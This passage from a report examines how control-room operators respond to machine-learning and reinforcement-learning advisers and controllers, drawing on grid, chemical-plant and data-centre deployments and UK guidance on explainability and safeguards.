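The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which uses a neural network, recommends a sequence of control actions when contingency analysis predicts a violation of the grid's limits. Contingency analysis is the routine calculation of what would happen if part of the grid failed. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of an early prototype in a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

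This pilot had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several power companies. After training, he resolved six scenarios both with and without ACAT, never seeing the same scenario twice in one day. Each trial lasted about ten minutes. The researchers recorded his completion times and actions, used variations in his heart rate as an indicator of mental load, and asked him about trust after each trial.

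ACAT did not help him. He was slightly faster without it, though the difference was not statistically significant, and his heart rate suggested that his mental load rose a little earlier when he had the tool. He mostly disregarded its recommendations and relied on the operations manual and his own experience. His average ratings of ACAT on the components of trust ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a five-point scale.

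He gave several reasons. ACAT identified locations by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so they had to translate a recommendation before using it. Its recommendations also differed from common operating practice, and he had not used the tool long enough to judge its reliability. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also improve the tool's performance.

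One person's results cannot show how operators in general would react, but they do help identify defects. The bus numbers are unrelated to machine learning and easy to replace. The researchers found that ACAT favoured actions that did not match operating procedures, which is more serious because an explanation of the network's reasoning would not have removed the conflict. They recommended closer contact between developers and operators. TenneT's developers had that contact throughout, and their dashboard draws substations in the same style as the operators' existing control system.

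### AI4REALNET's use cases and requirements

The evaluation at TenneT received funding from AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, gives its duration as October 2023 to March 2027 and its budget as about €4 million. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe use cases that the researchers developed with the grid companies RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways and the air traffic organisation NAV Portugal:

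- **Power grids:** An assistant recommends remedies for congestion in real time and learns from the operator's feedback.
- **Railways:** When a delay or defect disrupts the timetable, an AI system proposes or carries out changes to a train's speed, route or platform.
- **Air traffic:** Supervisors divide airspace into sectors, and split or merge these according to traffic and available staff. An AI system predicts when a change will be necessary, and either recommends it or makes it automatically.

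In the grid case, Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:30 and a power station needs 90 minutes to increase its output, the operator has to decide by 13:00. If the action is instead to switch a bus coupler, which takes five minutes, the operator has until 14:25. The time available for reading an explanation therefore depends on the action as well as the emergency, and a list of alternatives should make clear that some options expire earlier than others.

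AI4REALNET distinguishes three arrangements, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe in more detail:

- **AI-assisted full human control:** The system gathers information and may suggest actions, but the operator decides and acts. This is advisory mode, and it is the only arrangement GridOptions supports.
- **Joint decision-making:** The operator and the system can both observe, decide and act, and learn from each other. The operator may accept, reject or change the system's advice.
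- **Full AI-based control:** The system performs simple functions autonomously, and the operator combines them to accomplish larger tasks. After a fault, the operator must be able to take back detailed control.

Each arrangement calls for different explanations. An operator who receives advice needs to know its consequences before acting on it. In joint decision-making, the operator also needs to know what the system is doing, or the two may work against each other. Under full AI-based control, operators would need to know what each function does and when it fails, but ideally would never have to look inside the functions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call "black-box". In the most automated railway case, for example, supervisors review overall performance and adjust priorities or delay thresholds, so an explanation of each train's new route would help them little.

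Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to remain advisory until it has been shown to be reliable, robust and explainable enough for more autonomy. Operators already use it without an explanation of how it searches.

The requirements that the researchers drew up with the operating companies mostly deal with problems. Systems must withstand cyberattacks and faulty data, notify operators clearly of problems and allow a return to manual control. They should also reduce the number of screens that operators have to watch. Humans should supervise final decisions, but Mussi and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how far this is feasible. The question is hardest for the automatic versions of the railway and air traffic cases, where people may review a decision only after the system has carried it out.

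Mussi and colleagues also believe that simple explanations often fail because users have to take them on trust. They would rather let operators explore a system's behaviour themselves, for example by trying out assumptions and seeing the effects. Operators could then more easily discover when an explanation is plausible but false. Exploring this way takes time, so it suits training and day-ahead planning better than emergencies.

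### The project's software and trials

InteractiveAI, AI4REALNET's interface for operators, displays a live view of the network, a timeline of events, risk warnings and suggestions that the operator can adopt. AINETUS, the project's software package for power grids, combines InteractiveAI with the Grid2Op simulator, several RL agents, a dashboard for explanations, and functions that estimate uncertainty and predict when an agent will fail. The failure predictions continue the work on alarms in the 2021 grid competition. Bessa planned to integrate the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to release software in March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027.

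Unlike GridOptions, AINETUS should make it possible to test with people advice that comes from a trained policy and includes stated confidence and explanations. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, the evaluation has 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators. Some programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI agents perform under them. The protocols also include measures of human participants' workload, trust and user experience with InteractiveAI.

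The progress report describes technical results and test methods but does not cover how operators responded. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which lists the project's outputs as of May 2026, includes the test protocols and the study with TenneT's eight operators, but no report on the validation campaigns. That study concerns a search-based tool, not the project's RL agents.

Researchers have also tested a machine-learning assistant with railway staff outside these trials. *Cooperation between a human traffic manager and an AI assistant* describes the tool, which supports traffic managers in daily work and critical situations. The user tests were small, and the paper reports their results as preliminary.

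### What operators ask for and what they use

TenneT's operators requested four features for the GridOptions dashboard: a table comparing the plans, the detailed line loads each plan would produce, substation drawings in their usual style, and a warning about equipment they could not switch remotely. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues do not mention a request for an explanation of the algorithm.

Researchers can also ask operators why they refuse a plan. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed an operator grid arrangements and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the optimisation program, so that it can avoid proposing arrangements that break the same rules. This could have helped ACAT, which repeatedly recommended actions that conflicted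 with operating practice.

Such answers need checking, however, because the Swedish air traffic controllers did not describe their own preferences reliably. An objection may reflect a physical limit that the model leaves out, or it may reflect habit, which is a poor reason to exclude an arrangement permanently.

Operators' needs also change with the time available. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked senior and regional operators at TenneT to think aloud in two control-room sessions. The operators' decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how predictable the situation was. They have plenty of time the day before, when forecasts are uncertain, but have to act quickly close to real time, when the situation is clearer.

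Koster and colleagues designed a different way of working with the tool for each stage:

- **The day before:** The operator compares plans for different weather forecasts and has the program test each plan against the other forecasts. It is too early to commit to one.
- **During the day:** The operator fixes the arrangement of one substation and asks for the best addition to it, repeating this until there is a set of plans to adopt step by step.
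- **In real time:** After an unexpected outage, the operator restricts the search to one region and a computing time of less than five minutes, then adopts a single plan.

These designs give operators much more control than the GridOptions dashboard, which only lets them compare and select existing plans. They are the researchers' proposals, not evidence that operators make better decisions this way. They suggest that a long list of alternatives is most useful early on, and that operators in an emergency need one workable plan.

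The sessions also suggest that a confidence figure would be useful, since operators already consider how reliable forecasts are. Koster (2025) writes in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* that when forecasts turn out wrong, operators have to search scattered sources for a remedy under pressure. GridOptions does not quantify forecast uncertainty, so a plan that keeps every line below its limit under the forecast may look safe on the dashboard even if slightly more sunshine would cause an overload. The most useful confidence figure would therefore show how far conditions can change before the plan fails, rather than how highly the program rates the plan.

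Air traffic controllers seem to want brief explanations. For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) held workshops with expert controllers on which tasks to hand over to automation and when, how far ahead the system should show its intentions, and how selective its explanations should be. The interface shows the system's current state, its proposed actions, short reasons that controllers can act on, and who is responsible for each task.

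Measured behaviour supports some of these preferences better than others. TenneT's operators asked for detailed line loads and consulted them in the recorded sessions, which directly supports previewing the consequences of a recommendation. They also compared alternatives, but no one tested whether they would have made worse decisions if shown only one recommendation. The evidence for editing recommendations comes from outside the grid, from MAHALO and from Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments. MAHALO's fuller explanations did not increase acceptance overall, but they described the advice and its results rather than a trained policy's actual reasons, so the value of explaining those reasons remains largely untested.

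## Learned controllers in chemical plants and data-centre cooling

TenneT's operators worked with a search program. In an experiment with a simulated chemical plant, RL provided part of the advice. At some real chemical plants and data centres, learned controllers have run equipment directly instead of only giving advice.

### An assistant in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 graduate students of chemical engineering run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The students rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average. One group had written procedures on a screen. The other had the same procedures and an assistant that diagnosed faults and suggested what to do. (The paper puts the groups at 23 and 25 people, which would make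 48.)

Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails. The pressure drops, and the participant has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so that the pressure falls less quickly.
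3. A fault in the heat-recovery section sets off a flood of alarms. Adjusting the cooling water does not help, so the participant has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repairs the fault on site.

Most of the assistant is not RL. Its main part is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links faults, measurements, actions and costs over successive points in time. Engineers built it from the plant's physical equations and expert knowledge. It recommends the action a with the highest expected utility:

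EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

The sum runs over the possible states h of the plant. P(h | e) is the probability of state h given the measurements e, and U(a, h) is the benefit or cost of taking action a in state h. Suppose leaving automatic control on carries a 20 percent risk of tank damage costing 1 million dollars, and manual control reduces the risk to 1 percent. The expected utilities are −200,000 and −10,000 dollars, so the assistant recommends manual control. An engineer can read and dispute every number in this calculation.

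The diagram recommends a range, such as a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. An RL agent trained for that type of fault then supplies an exact value, such as 5.6. The readable diagram acts as a runtime safeguard on the opaque agent, because participants see the exact value only if it lies within the diagram's range. Otherwise they see only the range.

### Faster recovery and lower awareness

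Participants with the assistant reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, made more accurate adjustments and had fewer alarms. The differences in speed were statistically significant in the first two scenarios but not in the third, where the assisted group's accuracy fell and its reported workload rose. Across all scenarios, the final consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The researchers recommend the assistant particularly for moments when alarms overwhelm the operator, although it helped least in that situation.

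The assistant had a small effect on workload. On a standard six-question questionnaire, frustration was significantly lower with the assistant, but the other five scores and the overall score were not.

The researchers also measured situation awareness, which is how well a person understands what is happening and what will happen next. A questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference between the groups, but the group with the assistant scored significantly lower on questions asked during the scenarios. The paper's abstract lists increased awareness among the results, which contradicts its own data.

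The research team suspects overreliance, because people who work through a procedure take longer but learn more about the state of the plant. The assisted group may also have had less trouble to keep track of, since participants across both groups who had more alarms scored higher on awareness. Within the assisted group, those who followed the RL values more closely tended to be more aware, which is not what one would expect if overreliance had lowered awareness. Abbas and colleagues do not list either correlation among those that were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

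The experiment could not measure overreliance directly because it included no deliberately bad advice. The researchers treated the RL agent's values as ideal and counted every departure from them as an error, so an operator who rightly overruled the agent would have scored badly.

They also did not vary the explanations. Participants who found the assistant easier to understand scored higher on awareness, but a better grasp of the plant may account for both. Experiments that did vary explanations have had mixed results. In Marusich and colleagues' study, written explanations seemed to increase overreliance. In the *xSRL* study, a summary of the whole policy helped people understand unsafe agents, and people who can recognise an unsafe agent are better able to reject its proposals. Explanations therefore seem most likely to reduce overreliance when they help people see where a controller fails,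 and most likely to increase it when they only justify the controller's latest output.

Trust ratings are also a poor guide to whether operators will rely on an assistant. Abbas and colleagues examined six participants in the assisted group closely. The one with the most industrial experience relied on the written procedures and failed to control the plant, yet rated the assistant more trustworthy than the participant who had followed its advice did. The researchers think this person concluded afterwards that following the advice would have worked better.

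Abbas and colleagues propose a safeguard for the operator as well. They trained a model on alarms, plant data and participants' actions, and in the third scenario it predicted with 95.8 percent accuracy which participants would fail. Agents in the 2021 grid competition had to predict their own failures and call for a person, whereas this software could ask for permission to take over when it predicts that the operator will fail.

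### Google's cooling system

Google first used machine learning to advise on data-centre cooling. In 2016 DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described neural networks that had learned from past sensor data to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program could check its recommendations against operating limits. In a test at a working data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40 percent, which reduced the energy used for everything other than computing by 15 percent.

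Data-centre operators at Google vetted the AI system's cooling recommendations and carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without manual work. Gamble and Gao present this labour as the problem with advisory mode and do not mention opacity.

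By 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of combinations of actions, and picked the ones that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. Neither account describes this method as RL. It is closer to model predictive control with a learned model, because it chooses actions by their predicted effects, and it gives engineers a written list of constraints to inspect.

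Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which work at three stages:

- **Before an action:** The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the chosen actions against constraints that the operators have defined, and the local control system checks them again on arrival.
- **During operation:** The system continuously monitors whether the constraints hold, and the cloud software stays in constant contact with the equipment.
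- **When something goes wrong:** If the system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The transfer is gradual, to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules stand ready as a backup, and operators can override the system at any time.

These measures address the lack of guarantees and doubts about unseen conditions, but they do not explain any decision. The confidence check helps with unseen conditions only if the system's confidence is well calibrated, and Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often it rejected an action or handed over control.

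Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, cooling efficiency was about 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data. Their graph, however, plots a trailing twelve-month average, which climbs gradually even after a sudden improvement. The 30 percent figure measures electricity per unit of cooling, so it also cannot be compared directly with the earlier 40 percent.

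Some of the controller's actions surprised the operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, was impressed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saves energy elsewhere in the cooling system. The strategy was unfamiliar, but an experienced operator who saw it could recognise the simple physical reason for it. The reason for a series of 15 changes to a power grid is much harder to see.

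Google's figures for recent years do not isolate the controller's effect. Google reports a power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for all its data centres in 2025, but building design and equipment also affect that figure. *Energy-Efficient Cooling* reports that Google has also worked with the manufacturer Trane Technologies on controlling chiller plants in commercial buildings, this time with RL.

### Meta's airflow controller

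Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a clearer case of RL in closed-loop control. Since a pilot began in 2021, a learned policy has controlled only one quantity, the amount of air that fans supply to the servers. The permitted ranges for temperature (18 to 30 °C) and humidity stay fixed.

Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator rather than on working equipment, because a bad action could have overheated the servers. It started from past sensor readings, simulated different actions, and used those with the best rewards as examples for updating the policy. The simulator can also produce conditions that have not yet occurred, so fewer situations are new to the policy in operation.

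By Meta's own figures, the fans in the pilot region used 20 percent less energy on average and the site used 4 percent less water. Meta was extending the method to other existing data centres in 2024. The company's account does not cover what operators thought of the controller or how they could overrule it.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR and is now part of ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control could not do this well, particularly when the weather changed.

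The supplier, Yokogawa, used an RL method called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. Together with Yokogawa's own announcements, it shows how the controller gained autonomy:

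1. **Simulation:** From August 2020, the companies built a simulator of the plant and trained the policy on it.
2. **Engineering review:** Engineers examined the policy's actions using plant data and their knowledge of the process. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. **Advice:** For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
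4. **Closed-loop trial:** From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover.
5. **Routine use:** After about another year of testing, the company formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk it had been running for more than four years.

In the review described by Yokogawa (2022), engineers used past data to check whether the policy was stable and what it did when problems occurred. With live data, they also checked product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the actions the policy instructed them to take.

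*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, sets out quality requirements for seven industrial AI systems. One is the JSR controller, which only gave advice at the time. Its outputs have to stay within a safe range, and it has to behave stably under varying conditions and improve energy efficiency. The test data covered the past year of plant operation. The requirements do not include reasons for the controller's outputs. By contrast, a system that predicts pipe corrosion has to indicate which variables led to a warning, because maintenance engineers need to find the cause. Another, which sets operating parameters at a different company, has to signal when conditions are outside the range of its training. In these examples, systems therefore have to explain their outputs only where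 a person needs the explanation for the next task.

Operators were still uneasy when the closed-loop trial began, even after six months of reviewing advice. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff first say that they had no worries, because they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. But one of them then recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop it. The operators were nervous because the controller moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Their calls also show that being able to stop the controller is not enough if operators are unsure whether they are allowed to. The staff say that operators are now comfortable with the controller and that people can learn from its unusual moves.

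According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit the controller's outputs, and the plant's existing conventional alarms and the interlocks that block dangerous operations remain active. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

Yokogawa (2023), in a joint statement with ENEOS Materials, reports 40 percent less steam and carbon dioxide than under manual control. This reduction is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption. The companies also describe the controller as robust because the same model could stay in use after maintenance changed the plant. According to the later article, however, a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Unless the two accounts refer to different shutdowns, the evidence for robustness is weaker than the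 announcement suggests.

The plant's owner has confirmed the main results, a check that most suppliers' claims lack, but no outside body has published an evaluation. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage of Sakura's talk. According to Yokogawa's own article, the Yokogawa manager who proposed the trial and his main contact at JSR had served together on the committee that drew up Japan's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* summarises a revision of these guidelines that clarifies how an AI reliability assessment relates to conventional hazard analysis.

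### Aramco's gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents using the same RL method were running a larger process, the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such units remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas with an amine solution, then use steam to regenerate the solution.

Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system and its existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. The company reports that the plant then used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, and needed much less manual intervention.

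Only the supplier reports these results, and it describes them as initial findings from an evaluation that was still under way. An Aramco executive welcomes the project in the announcement but gives no figures, and no operator comments on it.

### What persuaded the operators

The four deployments have much in common:

| | Google cooling | Meta cooling | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
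| Review before use | Predictions checked against limits | Simulator | Simulator and plant data | Simulator |
| Trial period | Advisory stage first | Pilot in one region | Six months of advice, then 35 days | Three phases |
| Narrow scope | Restricted operating range | Airflow only | Two valves | One unit, in stages |
| Override by operators | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Conventional protection | Local checks and backup rules | Not reported | Alarms and interlocks | Existing safety functions |
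| Explanation of the policy | Not reported | Not reported | Engineers reviewed hard-to-explain behaviour | Not reported |
| Source of results | Developer and user | Developer and user | Supplier and owner | Supplier |

The table lists what the companies did, which may not be what convinced operators to accept the controllers. Only the accounts of Google and Yokkaichi include operators' reactions. Google's operators wanted to get rid of manual work. At Yokkaichi, staff mention being free to stop the controller, and Sakura credits the long review period with helping operators "understand and trust the model". Both groups had experience with the system's advice before it took control, and the controller relieved both of a tedious task.

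The Yokkaichi column differs from the cases in which operators refused advice. The air traffic controllers in MUFASA and the engineer who tested ACAT had their own ways of solving the problem, which competed with the machine's. ENEOS Materials passed over processes that conventional control already handled well and chose one that still needed frequent human action. Everyone involved wanted to automate it.

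Runtime safeguards were present in at least three of the four deployments, but they differ in the failures they can prevent. A limit on each output prevents an extreme valve movement but not a series of permitted movements that gradually leads to a bad result, so the plant also needs alarms and interlocks that respond to its actual condition. Grid operators would need a different safeguard, because a bus coupler has no safe middle position. The nearest equivalent is to simulate each switching action, including the loss of further elements, before carrying it out. The safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, should address how much credit a regulator should give to such layers.

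### Are explanations unnecessary?

In these cases, learned controllers run real equipment, sometimes in ways that surprise the staff, and no published account mentions an explanation for each decision. This does not show that operators need no explanations, but explaining each decision would have little use in closed-loop control. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi involved about 3,360 rounds of valve settings, and nobody had to approve them individually.

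This supports only the limited conclusion that operators can accept a learned controller without an explanation of its individual decisions. Explanation still played a part at Yokkaichi, where it served the engineers who decided whether to install the controller. They sent a policy back to training when they could not make sense of its behaviour, so operators saw only policies that the engineers understood well enough to vouch for. Yokogawa also lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its method, but does not say what is explained or to whom.

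Mistakes also become serious more slowly in these processes than on the grid. This difference matters more than the pace of decisions, since grid agents and Google's controller both act every five minutes. When the liquid level in a distillation column drifts from its target, operators can see the change and intervene. The controller at Yokkaichi works within 5 percent of the target level. Grid operators had almost no time to intervene in the Iberian blackout. Some plant processes are still dangerous. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so the independent protection at Fadhili is more important than anything the agents have learned.

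When results are frequent and visible, operators can base their trust on a track record. After a few weeks they have seen thousands of adjustments and know whether the product met its specification. But they learn little about rare errors, even from a long record. If serious errors occur at random, on average 0.75 times a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−0.75 × 4), or about 5 percent. Four years without a serious error make a higher rate unlikely, but are still compatible with one every two or three years. A chemical company with working interlocks may be able to accept that uncertainty. A grid company could not accept it for an error that might black out a region, and the emergencies in which it most needs advice are too rare to provide a track record.

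The published cases are probably not typical. Suppliers have little reason to announce a trial that operators ended early, and a data-centre company can drop a disappointing controller without telling anyone. The published cases therefore cannot show what share of attempts succeeded, or whether opacity was a cause of the failures. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other sites can achieve, though it still names Google's 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark.

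Dubie reports that only 31 percent of respondents to a data-centre industry survey by Uptime Institute (2026) trust AI to control equipment settings, and only 16 percent are comfortable with automated configuration changes. The questions concern AI in general, and many respondents may never have used a cooling controller with safeguards like Google's. Still, ten years after Google's first results, successful examples elsewhere have not persuaded most of the industry. Operators at Google and Yokkaichi gained confidence through months of experience with their own equipment, which reports of success at other sites cannot replace.

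Long use can also erode the manual skills that operators need when they override the controller. At Yokkaichi, operators who stop the AI have to adjust two valves by hand, because conventional control never managed them well. They did this several times an hour until 2022 but have had little occasion to do it since. The column's safety arrangements rely on operators being able to take over, yet none of the accounts of it mentions regular practice without the controller. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises the same concern about skills in data centres.

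## What parliamentary advisers and the British energy regulator ask for

The companies at Yokkaichi could decide for themselves when they had enough evidence to let a learned controller run a distillation column. A grid company has less freedom because its mistakes can cut off power to people who had no part in the decision. In Britain, Parliament's science advisers and the energy regulator both ask for explanations when AI is used in the energy system, but the regulator also accepts systems that nobody can fully explain.

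### The evidence behind Parliament's briefing

*Energy security and AI* (2024) is a briefing from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which informs members of the UK Parliament about technical subjects. It summarises uses of AI in the energy system, barriers to wider adoption, and policy ideas from people in the sector. A University of Sheffield publication with the same title names three Sheffield researchers as contributors and calls the briefing a government paper, but POST works for Parliament. The briefing is advice and creates no duties.

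REGlobal's *AI to drive UK's energy transition towards net zero* reprints an extract in which POST makes several claims about opaque AI. One is that people must be able to trace the chain of decisions in the electricity system because it is critical national infrastructure. The stakes justify this requirement without survey evidence, but it leaves open what a trace must contain. A log of measurements and actions would let an investigator reconstruct what a controller did, but not why.

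POST also states as fact that a lack of explainability has reduced confidence in AI and slowed its uptake in the energy sector. Researchers such as Butt and Schäfer give the same reason for slow adoption. In that passage, POST names no company that rejected a system because it was opaque, and gives no adoption figures. POST does not call opacity the main obstacle, and also lists a conservative management culture, poor access to data, a shortage of people who know both energy and computing, regulation, and ageing communications equipment.

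POST also warns that the people who run the electricity system may use programs that they do not, and in some cases cannot, understand, which would make it difficult for people to intervene. It reports no incident of this kind. It attributes the risk to the opacity of some models and the outsourcing of AI development to private companies. Only the first cause requires explainable AI. A customer would be just as helpless if a supplier kept a simple decision tree secret, but a better contract would solve that problem.

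POST also reports that academics want AI to be contestable as well as explainable, so that people can question a decision and revise it with the machine. GridOptions did not fully allow this, since TenneT's operators could compare plans but not enter their own. The case for contestability is expert opinion, and POST does not link it to any test of whether operators who can contest a decision make better decisions.

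### What the energy sector named as obstacles

*Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), by Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, also provides evidence on barriers. It draws on four roundtables, more than 40 discussions with experts and about 80 responses to two surveys. One survey went to technology providers and research organisations, and the other to utilities and network companies.

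Yu groups the most immediate constraints under four headings:

- **Data:** Companies often have data, but not quickly enough or in a form they can use for operations.
- **Moving beyond pilots:** The whole system benefits from AI, while individual organisations bear the costs and risks.
- **Governance, assurance and trust:** Companies lack clear methods for testing, validating and monitoring AI systems.
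- **Skills and institutions:** Existing arrangements date from a more centralised and predictable electricity system.

The list does not include explainability. When discussing trust, Yu points to a lack of assurance (evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough). Yu writes that without clear assurance frameworks, organisations may avoid risk "even where technologies are technically mature". This concern is closer to the third of the six reasons for refusal, a lack of guarantees, than to opacity.

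POST's claim could still be right. Some respondents may have meant opacity when they talked about trust, and Yu does not report how many named each obstacle. The surveys also covered AI of every kind, and a company may want less explanation of a maintenance forecast than of a switching decision. They addressed organisations, so they provide little evidence about control-room staff. Even so, if opacity were companies' main obstacle, it should have been obvious from so many conversations.

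The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) lists six barriers. The fourth, "risk, security and trust", includes opaque decision-making, manipulated training data, models that become less accurate over time, and weaknesses in the supply chain. Under this barrier, the government treats explainability, safety, resilience and security as qualities that need assurance.

### Why Ofgem singles out reinforcement learning

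Ofgem, which regulates Great Britain's energy markets and networks, published its first guidance on AI, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, in May 2025. The second edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, followed a year later and contains much more about explanation.

Ofgem writes that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and names neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. It gives three possible causes: dependence on training data, the complexity of the task, and the very large range of inputs. To illustrate the last cause, a grid with 50 lines, each with ten possible load levels, would have 10⁵⁰ combinations. Many could never occur, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

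By contrast, Ofgem says that systems without AI may be fully tested and explained. But whether a product counts as AI is a poor guide to how much explanation it needs. A small decision tree that engineers distil from an RL policy can be readable, and the conventional optimiser that Fritz and Bukhsh studied needed a separate analysis to explain its results.

The definition usefully implies that requiring a complete explanation of an AI system would amount to a ban, since nobody could provide one. Ofgem instead asks for "proportionate" explanation, based on the risk to consumers, the energy system and the market. But it sets no scale, so a company cannot look up how much explanation a controller of a given importance requires.

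Ofgem also expects companies to show that AI is the most appropriate technology for the job. That could be a harder test for RL than any demand for explanation. Zetto and colleagues found that, on the small test grid, search without a learned policy did about as well as search with one. A company that still wanted to use the policy would have to explain what the policy adds.

### Records, roles and escalation

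The second edition adds a new practice on transparency and explainability, which Ofgem developed after workshops in January and February 2026. It asks companies to do five things in a proportionate way:

- Set up clear processes and make particular people accountable for monitoring, validating and interpreting the AI system's results.
- Meet requirements for transparency and explainability at every stage, from design to decommissioning.
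- Keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, where necessary in enough detail for others to review the inputs and check the processing.
- Allow users to escalate decisions that appear incorrect, biased or opaque.
- Give people meaningful and easily understood information about the use of AI.

Record-keeping would be the easiest requirement for a learned grid controller to meet. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year. For each decision, a company could store the measurements, the action and the policy version, and an engineer could later run the same policy on the same inputs. These records would help an investigator far more than an operator, who has no time to consult them.

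A controller's reasons are harder to record than its actions. In its guidance, Ofgem asks for explanations that are clear, accessible and suited to their audience, but it does not ask companies to check that they are faithful to how the controller made its decisions. A company could satisfy the wording of the guidance with plausible but misleading explanations, like the capacitor-bank example in *XRL-LLM*. Requiring a faithfulness test would narrow this gap.

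The escalation rule is more promising. With a written procedure, the operators at Yokkaichi would have known whether they could stop the controller without phoning to ask. Ofgem also treats a decision's opacity as reason enough to escalate it, so an operator could question the decision without first proving it wrong.

In advisory mode, escalation only causes delay, because nothing happens until a person acts. In closed-loop control, a controller with a five-minute cycle takes 12 more actions while a manager spends an hour considering the first. The escalation procedure therefore needs a rule for the meantime, such as an immediate return to conventional control. Ofgem leaves such details to the company.

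Clear roles are relevant to accountability, the fifth reason for refusal. Ofgem holds organisations accountable for the consequences of the AI they use, and says they cannot outsource this responsibility to a supplier. It does not say how a company should treat an operator who followed bad advice in good faith, or one who rejected good advice. An operator who fears an inquiry might care more about how the company would treat them than about any explanation on the screen.

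### What Ofgem asks of controllers that act on equipment

Ofgem's sector examples include AI that controls physical systems, such as battery storage. Ofgem warns that if the AI works badly, it could damage the device or shut equipment down when it should not, and the effects may spread through the network.

For these uses, Ofgem recommends:

- a risk assessment that covers the whole life of the system
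- control measures such as functional safety, the engineering discipline behind automatic protection, and guardrails that keep the system in a safe state
- an assessment of how a failure would affect the wider network
- a design that allows for the system's complexity and its interactions with people
- testing and monitoring of the model and its safeguards
- training for operators in how to recognise a malfunction and intervene.

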